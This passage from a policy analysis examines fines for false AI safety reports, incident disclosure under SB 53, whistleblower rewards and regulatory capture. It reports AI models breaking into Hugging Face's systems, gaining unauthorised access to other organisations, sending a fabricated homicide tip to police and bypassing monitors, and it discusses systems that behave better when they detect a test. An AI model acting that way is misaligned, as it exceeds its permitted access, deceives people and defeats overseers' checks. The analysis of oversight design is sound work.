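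Confidentiality reduces L directly. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will start publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The exemption probably makes companies more willing to report, though the public learns less. Because there are so few developers, readers of the summaries may still be able to guess which one had an incident.

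Fines for false statements can also discourage corrections, because a developer that corrects last year's report admits that it published something untrue. Anthropic made such a correction in August, when it raised its rating for chemical and biological risk. A law that fined every false statement would make these corrections expensive. The good-faith exemption rewards some ignorance, but it also protects companies that recheck their own work. A legislature could keep that protection for companies that promptly correct their errors.

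### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

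The OpenAI case apparently fell outside this rule. According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois define the same four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think each condition is open to argument and the last is the hardest to meet. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The state attorney general has since announced an investigation into it.

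OpenAI therefore disclosed something that SB 53 probably didn't require it to, which deserves some credit. But it had much less to gain from silence than the developer in the example. According to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, so there was a good chance that someone would trace it to OpenAI. The case is weak evidence that a company would disclose an incident nobody else had noticed.

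The disclosure also created legal problems for OpenAI. In the same letter, the 15 attorneys general threatened "decisive action" and asked the company to preserve its records and stop evaluations of that kind. A nonprofit sued OpenAI, which says the suit has no merit. Other developers will have noticed this response. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

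Some of the information came late, and some is still missing. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report of 26 August that an internal team had seen its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that the significance was not escalated. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, raised this in a letter to Anthropic. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it handled the incident.

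None of this proves a misreport. The staff who saw the early signs may not have understood them, and the investigators published the limits on their work.

### Anthropic's incidents and the false tip

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had run the tests months earlier without noticing the incidents, the earliest of which was in April, according to Casar's letter. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR. The first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained this incident. The evidence was already in Anthropic's files, but a fine for false statements would have given it no reason to look sooner.

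Casar complained that Anthropic's answers to Congress were incomplete. For example, the company had not disclosed how often a model used internally had acted outside its authorised environment in the past year. Anthropic also redacted another incident from its August risk report. The Next Web reports that, according to an AI model's review of the report, the company could have published the incident in some form. These disclosures are partial, but readers can at least see that information is missing.

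On 18 July, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was practising tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site's filter treated the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic took about ten weeks to discover the incident, on 28 September, and another nine days to tell the police, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

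For the first 72 of those 81 days, Anthropic didn't know about the tip. Only the last nine were a reporting delay that a shorter deadline could have affected. SB 53 probably didn't cover the incident, since nobody was hurt and the model was not trying to deceive Anthropic. Even if it had, nine days would have been well within its 15-day limit, which starts when the developer discovers the problem.

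The false tip came from Anthropic's model and was not a misreport by the company, which published an account of it. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* adds that the model's instructions prohibited several risky actions but not filling in forms. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of voluntary honesty than OpenAI's, because the police didn't know about the tip and might never have traced it. However, Anthropic also had less to lose by disclosing, because the tip did little harm.

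### Which incidents should developers report?

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants developers to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face intrusion but not the Philadelphia tip, because the model didn't breach any organisation's security when it sent the tip. Arnold and Llerena favour a broader rule based on whether an incident would change what the government or the public understands about the risks.

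A broad disclosure rule could produce a huge number of reports. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. Most were not public, and none was known to have caused tangible harm. Kaplow and Shavell warn that processing confessions also costs money, which can exceed the savings from self-reporting when violations are minor. Arnold and Llerena suggest combining minor incidents in periodic reports and requiring fast notice only for the most serious ones.

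Compulsory reporting may also achieve little if companies still lose by being candid. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models banks that pool their warnings about money laundering. Each bank bears the cost of its own warnings while its competitors share the benefit, so banks understate the risks they see. In the simulations, compulsory sharing achieved 56% of the best possible outcome, compared with 54% for no sharing. Paying banks for warnings that later proved accurate raised this to 87%. Regulators would find it harder to judge the accuracy of AI warnings, because many dangers never lead to a confirmed harm. However, they could reduce the fines of developers whose warnings helped others find the same fault.

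### Whistleblowers

A developer can decide what to publish but can't fully control what its employees reveal. Suppose ten of them know that a report is false, and each has a 3% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 26%. Employees can also expose deliberate ignorance, which is otherwise almost undetectable. For example, one of them may have proposed a test that a manager refused to run. A developer may respond by telling fewer people about its results, but that makes the research harder.

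In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports their complaint that whistleblowers could lose vested shares under confidentiality agreements. SB 53 now bans retaliation against employees who report serious safety risks or violations of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and a whistleblower who wins in court can recover legal fees.

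SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, unlike American financial law. Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission has been able to pay them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards by this change with companies already covered by similar state laws. They estimated that the change reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

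Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found a related pattern in 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where they could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, but only 14% elsewhere. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, since health care differs from other industries in other ways, but both studies suggest that money makes employees more willing to speak up.

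Copying this system into SB 53 would do little while the law's fines are so small. A reward of 30 per cent of a $1 million fine would be $300,000, which might not make up for a lost career at a company where some employees own shares worth millions. A reward could also discourage early internal warnings if employees wait for a problem to become a violation. The law could limit this by giving a developer the discount for confessing only if it reports before a whistleblower does, which would encourage it to act quickly on internal complaints. Angelucci and Han note that corporate confession schemes often also protect the employees involved, but schemes for employees who confess on their own are rare.

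A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how uncertain an employee's position can be. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. The researchers allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that the company said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

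OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust beyond what the three researchers described in their public letter. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promised to keep working with outside assessors. The public evidence does not settle which account is right, and the dispute does not show that any OpenAI safety report was false.

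SB 53 may not protect the researchers even if they are right. It covers disclosures to the attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company who can investigate or fix the problem, but not to outside evaluators such as METR, who may be best able to judge whether a worrying result is serious.

The three researchers also warned that their dismissal was discouraging their former colleagues from speaking. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because other employees don't know exactly what the researchers did and may decide that any contact with outsiders is risky. If each of the ten employees in the earlier example had only a 1% chance of speaking, the chance of detection would fall from 26% to about 10%. The fine needed to deter a misreport worth $100 million would rise from about $380 million to more than $1 billion.

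## When the regulator serves the firms it oversees

Most results so far assume an honest regulator, which punishes every misreport it can prove (e = 1). A regulator that favours developers may write weak rules, avoid looking for lies or excuse the ones it finds. A larger fine can then reduce deterrence, because it gives developers a stronger reason to press for leniency.

### Defining capture

The best-known account is Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can use the state's power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as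 heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought them rare. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although economists now associate it with him.

Stigler thought economists should infer a rule's purpose from who gains and who loses by it. But every rule makes somebody richer, so finding a winner doesn't by itself show what the rule was for.

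*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews research on how firms gain influence, including through job offers, selective information and threats. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* paraphrases Dal Bó's definition of capture as a process by which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. This definition covers regulators who never meant to help the industry, but "influence" alone is too broad, because it includes a developer persuading a regulator to correct a mistake.

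Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly. It occurs when an industry deliberately directs regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards its own interests, either in the law or in how officials apply it. Anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it, and show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour. They also have to show that the industry's efforts could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of that shift.

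People often allege capture on little evidence. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to grow more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted.

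The hardest part of identifying capture is deciding what the public interest required. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld as the standard. This works fairly well for false safety reports. If a law bans materially false statements and a regulator repeatedly excuses proven ones, the regulator has departed from the law. The standard works badly when the industry also influenced the statute.

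Stigler focused mainly on industries that want more regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get a regulator to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them. They think this kind is now more common, and it is the kind that lowers e.

### Other reasons for leniency

Suppose a regulator has good evidence that a developer lied and does nothing. Capture is only one possible explanation.

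| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Developers worked to make the regulator lenient, and it became so | Pressure from developers, followed by repeated leniency that the law does not justify |
| Bribery | An official took something of value to drop the case | A payment tied to the decision |
| Incompetence | Officials misunderstood the evidence | Mistakes that hurt developers about as often as they help them |
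| Lack of staff | Nobody had time to bring the case | Strong cases against many kinds of company left waiting |
| Useful advice | The developer showed that the evidence was wrong | Independent experts who reach the same conclusion |

These explanations can overlap. Regular bribery would be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, though a single bribe would not. A staff shortage could also result from capture if developers had lobbied to cut the regulator's budget.

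Useful advice from industry is hard to distinguish from capture, because both involve frequent contact between the regulator and the firms. Reiss (2014) criticises the presumption that close relationships between regulators and industry are bad. A regulator of AI has to talk to developers, who know most about their own models. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that the political scientist Nolan McCarty has shown that in complex fields, even a regulator that pursues the public interest may seem to favour the industry because it needs the industry's information. The resulting regulation may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

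Regulators can also adopt the industry's outlook without noticing, which James Kwak calls cultural capture. An official who has spent years among AI engineers may sincerely come to think that a missing test result is a technicality. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if the firms set out to shape officials' views and the public is worse off as a result. They admit that this demanding standard may miss some real cases. But a false report goes unpunished whatever the official's motives, so the deterrence formula only requires the low value of e.

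Elected politicians can also make a regulator lenient. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many commentators described the US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, as captured. Christopher Carrigan found that the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and legislators had also pushed it to favor the industry and given it aims that may have conflicted.

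### A rule that firms and the public both wanted

In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Existing stations benefited because the decision left less room for competitors, and scholars long treated it as a classic case of capture.

David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the historical record and found essentially no evidence that the stations had put improper pressure on the regulator. Every major interest group, from listeners to the makers of radio sets, supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts, so the stations had little need to apply such pressure.

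The radio decision is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because nobody has shown that the stations moved the commission away from the public interest. It looks like capture if you infer its purpose from who gained, as Stigler recommended, but that approach would count any good rule that a company supports as capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition therefore gives the better answer here.

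Some rules benefit both the public and the largest firms at the expense of smaller ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close. Support from the largest AI developers for a strict reporting law would therefore be weak evidence of capture. The evidence would be stronger if they had also obtained a provision that burdened small rivals and did little for safety.

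### Where the models need an honest regulator

The models in earlier sections need somebody honest to write the rule, choose how much to check, judge the evidence and impose the penalty.

The fine calculations assumed that the legislature wanted to deter misreports. A captured rule-writer can set a low fine, which is easy for voters to notice, or define a violation so narrowly that prosecutors can rarely prove one. Suppose a law bans false statements about "verified" dangers, and a danger counts as verified only once the developer agrees that it exists. Even a $10 billion fine would deter no one, because q would be close to zero.

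**Choosing how much to check.** In the inspection game, the equilibrium share of false reports was k/r, the cost of a check divided by the value of a catch to the regulator. With k = 2 and r = 10, 20% of reports were false. If the head of the agency also loses political support worth 7 by catching a developer, the value of a catch drops to 3 and the share of false reports rises to 67%. If the lost support is worth more than 8, a catch is worth less than a check costs, so the regulator never checks and every developer lies. Committing to a checking rate in advance doesn't help if a captured regulator chooses the rate, since it can choose a very low one.

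The result of even a well-designed test depends on who marks it. deVadoss proposes a sealed audit for AI systems that behave better when they recognise a test. The auditor secretly chooses a random sample of the system's real tasks in advance and reveals the choice only afterwards, so the system can't tell which tasks count. In one calculation, a system failed 6% of its tasks, above the 5% limit. It passed an ordinary audit 74% of the time if it recognised every test, but passed a sealed audit only 0.2% of the time.

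The sealed audit depends on an independent party deciding which tasks the system failed, and deVadoss acknowledges that a company which controlled those decisions could corrupt the result. A captured regulator could do the same on the company's behalf. A system that fails 8% of its tasks would average 32 failures in a sample of 400, where the limit is 11. If the regulator excused two in three failures, the system would pass more often than not, even if the sample had been kept secret.

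A captured regulator can fail to impose a penalty even when the rule is clear, the check is thorough and the verdict is correct. It may accept a promise to improve instead of collecting a fine, or let the case drag on until people lose interest.

A developer needs to succeed at only one of these stages. If reformers make the penalty automatic, the developer can instead try to influence how the rule is worded or how the evidence is assessed.

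### When a larger fine lowers the expected penalty

Suppose investigators can prove half of all misreports, so q = 50%. The fine is 100, and the regulator imposes it in 80% of proven cases. The expected penalty is

0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40.

The legislature then doubles the fine to 200. With an honest regulator, the expected penalty would rise from 50 to 100. But developers now have twice as much to lose from each proven case, so they press harder. They might hire more lobbyists, ask friendly legislators to call the agency or threaten years of litigation. If this reduces the enforcement probability to 30%, the expected penalty is

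0.5 × 0.3 × 200 = 30.

A misreport worth 35 to a developer would have been unprofitable under the old fine but is profitable under the new one.

A larger fine weakens deterrence whenever it reduces e × F. Doubling the fine does this if the enforcement probability e falls below half its old value, or 40% in the example. A small increase does this if raising the fine by 1% lowers e by more than 1%.

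The next table shows the values around the example. Developers don't fight fines of up to 60, and each unit above that lowers the enforcement probability by half a percentage point.

| Fine | Enforcement probability | Expected penalty | Expected penalty with an honest regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 80% | 40 | 50 |
| 130 | 65% | 42.25 | 65 |
| 200 | 30% | 30 | 100 |
| 260 | 0% | 0 | 130 |

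In this hypothetical example, the most effective fine is 130. A fine of 200 deters no better than one of 60, and a fine of 260 deters nobody because the regulator never imposes it. Nobody has measured how the size of a fine affects the chance that an AI regulator will impose it.

Raising q avoids the problem, at least in this example. If better investigation raised q from 50% to 75% while the fine stayed at 100, the expected penalty would rise from 40 to 60. A developer facing a proven case would have no more at stake than before, so it would have no new reason to press the regulator. But it might start lobbying against the investigators' budget.

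### When a larger fine still helps

A larger fine still deters more misreports if enforcement doesn't fall too far. If e had dropped from 80% to 50% in the example, the expected penalty would have risen to 50. A larger fine also deters more if the regulator's leniency doesn't depend on the size of the fine. An agency that excuses 70% of proven cases because its officials share the industry's outlook may keep excusing 70% after the fine doubles, and the expected penalty would then double from 15 to 30.

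The cost of applying pressure matters too. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a larger fine still deters because it also raises the bribe.

Suppose bribery would lose the officer and the offender 100 in total, counting the officer's forgone reward and both sides' expected penalties for bribery. If the fine is below 100, bribery isn't worthwhile, so the officer reports the offender. If the fine is above 100, they agree on a bribe and share the saving, which is the fine minus 100. If the officer gets 70% of the saving, an offender facing a fine of 200 pays 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170 on average. Doubling the fine from 100 to 200 therefore leads to bribery, but it still raises the offender's cost from 100 to 170.

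The example with falling enforcement did not include what developers spend on pressure. If the larger fine leads a developer to spend an extra 20 per proven case, the developer's expected cost is 0.5 × (60 + 20) = 40, the same as before the fine doubled. The larger fine deters less than the old one only if developers can buy this leniency for less than 20 per proven case, and it deters more if they have to spend more than that.

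AI developers may well be able to influence their regulator at little extra cost. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, list several ways for an industry to influence an agency besides bribes, including future jobs, friendships, help from elected officials and not criticising the agency in public. A developer that needs to hire a policy expert anyway loses little by choosing a friendly former official. It may also keep a lobbying team whether or not it ever lies, in which case the team's cost doesn't deter any particular false report. Threatening to sue can be even cheaper, because the developer doesn't have to pay for the lawsuit if the regulator gives in.

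### Reducing what firms have at stake

Laffont and Tirole (1991) analyse an agency that stands between Congress and a monopoly. The firm's costs may be high or low, and Congress doesn't know which, so a low-cost firm can make extra profit by pretending its costs are high. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs. Like the supervisor in Tirole's earlier work, it can hide this proof but can't invent it.

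Suppose a firm earns an extra $100 million if the agency stays silent, and giving officials benefits worth $1 costs the firm $4 because it has to use roundabout and risky methods. The firm can then offer officials benefits worth at most $25 million. Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it $25 million for the proof. Congress can also reduce the firm's extra profit. If that profit were $60 million, a reward of $15 million would be enough.

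Congress reduces the profit a low-cost firm can make by imitating a high-cost one. It does this by weakening high-cost firms' incentives to cut their costs, which also makes those firms less efficient. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the best response to capture is to reduce interest groups' stakes in regulation and reward the agency for the information it supplies.

A large fine for misreporting gives a developer more to gain from a lenient regulator. This is a reason to prefer several moderate penalties, controlled by different officials, to one enormous penalty that a single official can waive. But a fine that is too small deters nobody, even when an honest regulator always collects it.

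Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress wants what is best for society, an assumption they call an oversimplification. They suggest that the "agency" in the model could stand for a government agency together with the congressional committee that oversees it, but the rest of the legislature, as the principal, must still be honest. In a footnote, Polinsky and Shavell similarly assume that the people who detect bribery never take bribes themselves.

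Punishing corrupt officials more heavily can also backfire, as it may in Mookherjee and Png's pollution model. Polinsky and Shavell point out that Mookherjee and Png's case for eliminating bribery relies on unlimited fines. Most officials could not pay a fine as large as what a big AI developer has at stake.

### Using penalties against rivals and honest evaluators

A captured regulator can also punish the wrong people. Stigler describes how railroads used state limits on truck weight to fight competition from trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more, which made it a competitor of the railroads. If the limits had been meant to protect the roads, they would not have depended on how many stations a truck served.

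An AI regulator could do something similar with a law against false reports. Suppose it imposes the fine of 200 in 30% of proven cases against a favoured developer and in every proven case against a rival. With q at 50%, the expected penalty for a misreport is 30 for the favoured developer and 100 for the rival. Doubling the fine again would widen the gap from 70 to 140 if the enforcement probabilities stayed the same. The rival might also have to spend heavily to defend honest reports, especially if the law bans something as vague as a "misleading" statement.

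Evaluators are even more exposed, because a regulator can often find some small error in an alarming report and treat it as a misreport. Let h be the chance that the regulator punishes an evaluator for an honest report of bad news. A false reassurance brings punishment with probability q × e, so the penalty makes honesty more attractive by only

(q × e − h) × F.

With q = 50% and e = 30%, a false reassurance is punished 15% of the time. If h, the chance that an honest report is punished, is 5%, then with a fine of 200 the evaluator can expect to pay 20 more for lying than for being honest. If h is 20%, the evaluator can expect to pay 10 less for lying, and doubling the fine doubles this incentive to lie.

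Polinsky and Shavell's model has the same structure. If offenders expect to pay $1,000 and innocent people expect to pay $200 because officers might frame them, breaking the law costs only an extra $800. The model assumes that the guilty are always more likely to be punished than the innocent. Otherwise, people would have a reason to commit offences to avoid punishment, a situation Polinsky and Shavell call unrealistic. It is unrealistic for ordinary crime under an honest state, but less so for an evaluator whose regulator wants to hear only good news.

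An official also needs a reason to frame someone. In their model, an official gains from framing only if the reward exceeds q × f/(1 − q), where q is now the chance that someone exposes the framing and f is the official's fine for it. If the chance is 20% and the fine is 100, the reward has to exceed 25. A developer could reward the official with a job later. Letting evaluators appeal to an independent body would raise the chance of exposure, and at 50% the reward would have to exceed 100.

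### Limiting discretion

Stigler's followers often concluded that the remedy for capture was to abolish the regulation. Moss and Carpenter think this is right only for "strong" capture, where the regulation does more harm than good. Suppose a reporting law has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and capture reduces the benefits by 30. The law still has a net benefit of 10, so capture is "weak" and reform makes more sense than repeal. If capture reduced the benefits by 50, the public would be better off without the law. Abolition is an especially odd remedy for corrosive capture, because the industry wanted less regulation in the first place.

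A legislature can instead take decisions away from officials, for example by fixing the penalty for each proven misreport. If the regulator in the earlier example had to collect the fine of 200 in every proven case, the expected penalty would be 100 instead of 30. Laffont and Tirole note that restricting a benevolent authority can only do harm in their model, but restrictions may help when nobody in charge is benevolent.

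The best evidence on the drawbacks of limiting regulators' discretion comes from another trial in Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The extra inspections were spread at random, so officials couldn't target the plants they suspected.

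The treated plants became only slightly more compliant. Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator targeted, which suggests that officials knew where to find them. When officials chose the plants, they inspected half of them less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and her co-authors used the trial to model the regulator's choices, and estimated that targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

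That estimate comes from a model and covers only one regulator, but it gives a rough idea of how much is lost by removing a regulator's discretion. If it held for AI, random checks would do better than targeted ones only if capture wasted more than two-thirds of the value of targeting. A partly captured regulator with good information might therefore still be worth trusting to choose what to check.

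But the trial was about where to inspect, not what to do about proven violations. A legislature could let the regulator choose most inspections, require others to be chosen at random without its influence, and fix the minimum penalty in advance. Officials could still use their knowledge to target inspections, but they would lose the power most useful to a developer already caught lying, which is the power to reduce the penalty below that minimum. The minimum would still be too harsh in some cases, and an official who thought so might decline to find a violation at all, which would lower q instead of e.

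### More than one enforcer

If several agencies can punish the same misreport, a developer has to influence all of them. Suppose three enforcers each independently impose the fine of 200 in 30% of proven cases. At least one then acts in about 66% of proven cases, so the expected penalty is 66 instead of 30, even if the developer never pays more than one fine. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argue that separating regulators also leaves each with only part of the information and less to offer a firm in a corrupt deal.

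The three enforcers' decisions may not be independent, because one call from a powerful politician could influence them all. Moss and Carpenter, drawing on McCarty's work on complex industries, also warn that dividing a small field of experts among agencies can leave each agency too weak to understand the evidence and more dependent on the industry. If each enforcer independently had a 5% chance of wrongly punishing an honest report, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14%.

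Having several regulators doesn't help if a company can choose which one oversees it. Carpenter and Moss describe how banks have picked markets or legal forms that put them under the least rigorous regulator, and how two federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they oversaw. Each enforcer therefore needs the power to act when the others don't. A national law that removed the states' powers would leave AI developers with only one agency to influence.

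### Publication and private lawsuits

A regulator that must publish its reasons for dropping a proven case can't be lenient as quietly. Outsiders could then estimate e by comparing proven cases with penalties. Publication also costs the developer business, a loss the regulator can't waive. If that loss were 30 for each proven misreport, the expected penalty in the central example would rise from 30 to 45, enough to deter the misreport worth 35.

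Some evidence suggests that publicity weakens an industry's influence. Moss and Carpenter cite the Superfund law of 1980, which Congress passed over the chemical industry's objections after national coverage of toxic waste at Love Canal. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that mine safety regulators became more aggressive after highly publicised disasters. But these examples involve visible harm, and a hidden AI capability may never produce a story for reporters to cover. Publication can also reveal dangerous details or discourage developers from reporting their own problems.

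Private lawsuits let people outside the government act when the regulator won't. Judges with lifetime tenure are usually harder to influence than agency staff, and a court can make an agency show that it had evidence for a decision. Elizabeth Magill therefore recommends wider use of judicial review, but notes that it happens only after the decision and only if someone with the right to sue does so. A member of the public misled about a remote risk may not have that right, though someone harmed by a chatbot may.

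Lawsuits are also expensive for honest developers, who may settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial. And large companies can use the courts to challenge a strict rule or sue a critic. The right to challenge inaction is particularly important against corrosive capture, because a regulator that quietly shelves a case may never issue a decision for anyone to appeal. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz propose that the White House office that reviews federal regulations should also review agencies' failures to act.

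### A formal role for public-interest groups

In 1991 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, a system that makes a public-interest group a third party to regulation. The group would see all the information the regulator has, sit in on its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. A developer that had won over the regulator would still have to satisfy the group.

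The group would not need to win often. In the central example, the regulator drops 70% of proven cases after the fine doubles. If the group took up those cases and obtained the full fine in one of every seven, the enforcement probability would rise from 30% to 40%, and the expected penalty would return to 40.

Laffont and Tirole's model shows why a group's access to information matters as much as its influence over the agency. In one version, people who live near a polluting plant can also influence the agency. When Congress is badly informed, the firm benefits because it can exaggerate its costs, and the residents benefit because Congress orders less production. If Congress can't do without the plant, better-organised residents raise the firm's profit. Laffont and Tirole add that a stronger group could be good for society if it brought its own information and checked the agency. Their companion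 paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions* (1988), finds that the choice between two regulatory mandates depends partly on how effective such watchdogs are at public hearings.

Public-interest groups can also be captured, or become so hostile to an industry that they block reasonable settlements. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the role contestable, so that another group can replace one that has grown too friendly or too extreme. That requires several competent groups. Daniel Schwarcz's research on consumer representatives suggests that they work best when they share a clear purpose and have legitimacy and expertise.

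AI safety groups would find some of this difficult because they would need staff who could understand a biological-risk evaluation and permission to read the parts too dangerous to publish. A government could give vetted members access under secrecy rules, but if the regulator did the vetting, it could exclude its most capable critics.

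## Evidence of industry influence over AI oversight

No AI regulator is publicly known to have proved that a safety report was false, so nobody can yet calculate how often regulators leave proven cases unpunished. Less direct evidence on capture comes from research on how AI companies try to influence policy, legislative documents showing how one fine shrank, and recent government action against the largest developers. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, none of this amounts to capture unless policy moved away from the public interest in the industry's favour and the industry's own efforts contributed to that shift.

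### What policy experts said

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that built general-purpose models. Each looked at a table of ways to influence policy and picked those they thought mattered most at the time.

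| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management, or withholding and selecting facts | 9 |
| Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

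Information management bears most directly on false safety reports. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and another described companies that answer official questions slowly or incompletely. By withholding or delaying information, a company lowers the detection probability q and can keep a regulator from building a case, so it doesn't need to persuade the regulator to drop one.

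Some experts also worried that companies were setting the agenda by publishing voluntary safety policies. California later built SB 53 around frameworks that developers write for themselves, and Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and other companies already did. The experts seem to have been right, but legislators could have had their own reasons for this design, such as how fast the technology changes.

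Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence it had. They also disagreed about what policy should achieve. They named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews. This disagreement makes capture hard to identify, because anyone alleging it has to say what the public interest required.

Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. A bigger limit is that no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI at the time, so the experts could say almost nothing about the enforcement probability e. One expert recalled that Facebook had carried racially targeted housing advertisements for years because officials didn't understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. This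 example points to incompetence and lack of staff, which can also leave violations unpunished without any capture.

### Counting tactics in the news

In 2026, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, made a larger count by sorting the industry's tactics into 27 mechanisms and looking for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a private forum where researchers had shared them, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act.

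One study found 249 instances of industry influence over AI oversight. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around existing law. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15.

The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The counts therefore don't measure how common either practice is. The coding was also difficult. Two people read each article separately. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then settled the disagreements together, but another team might well have reached a different total.

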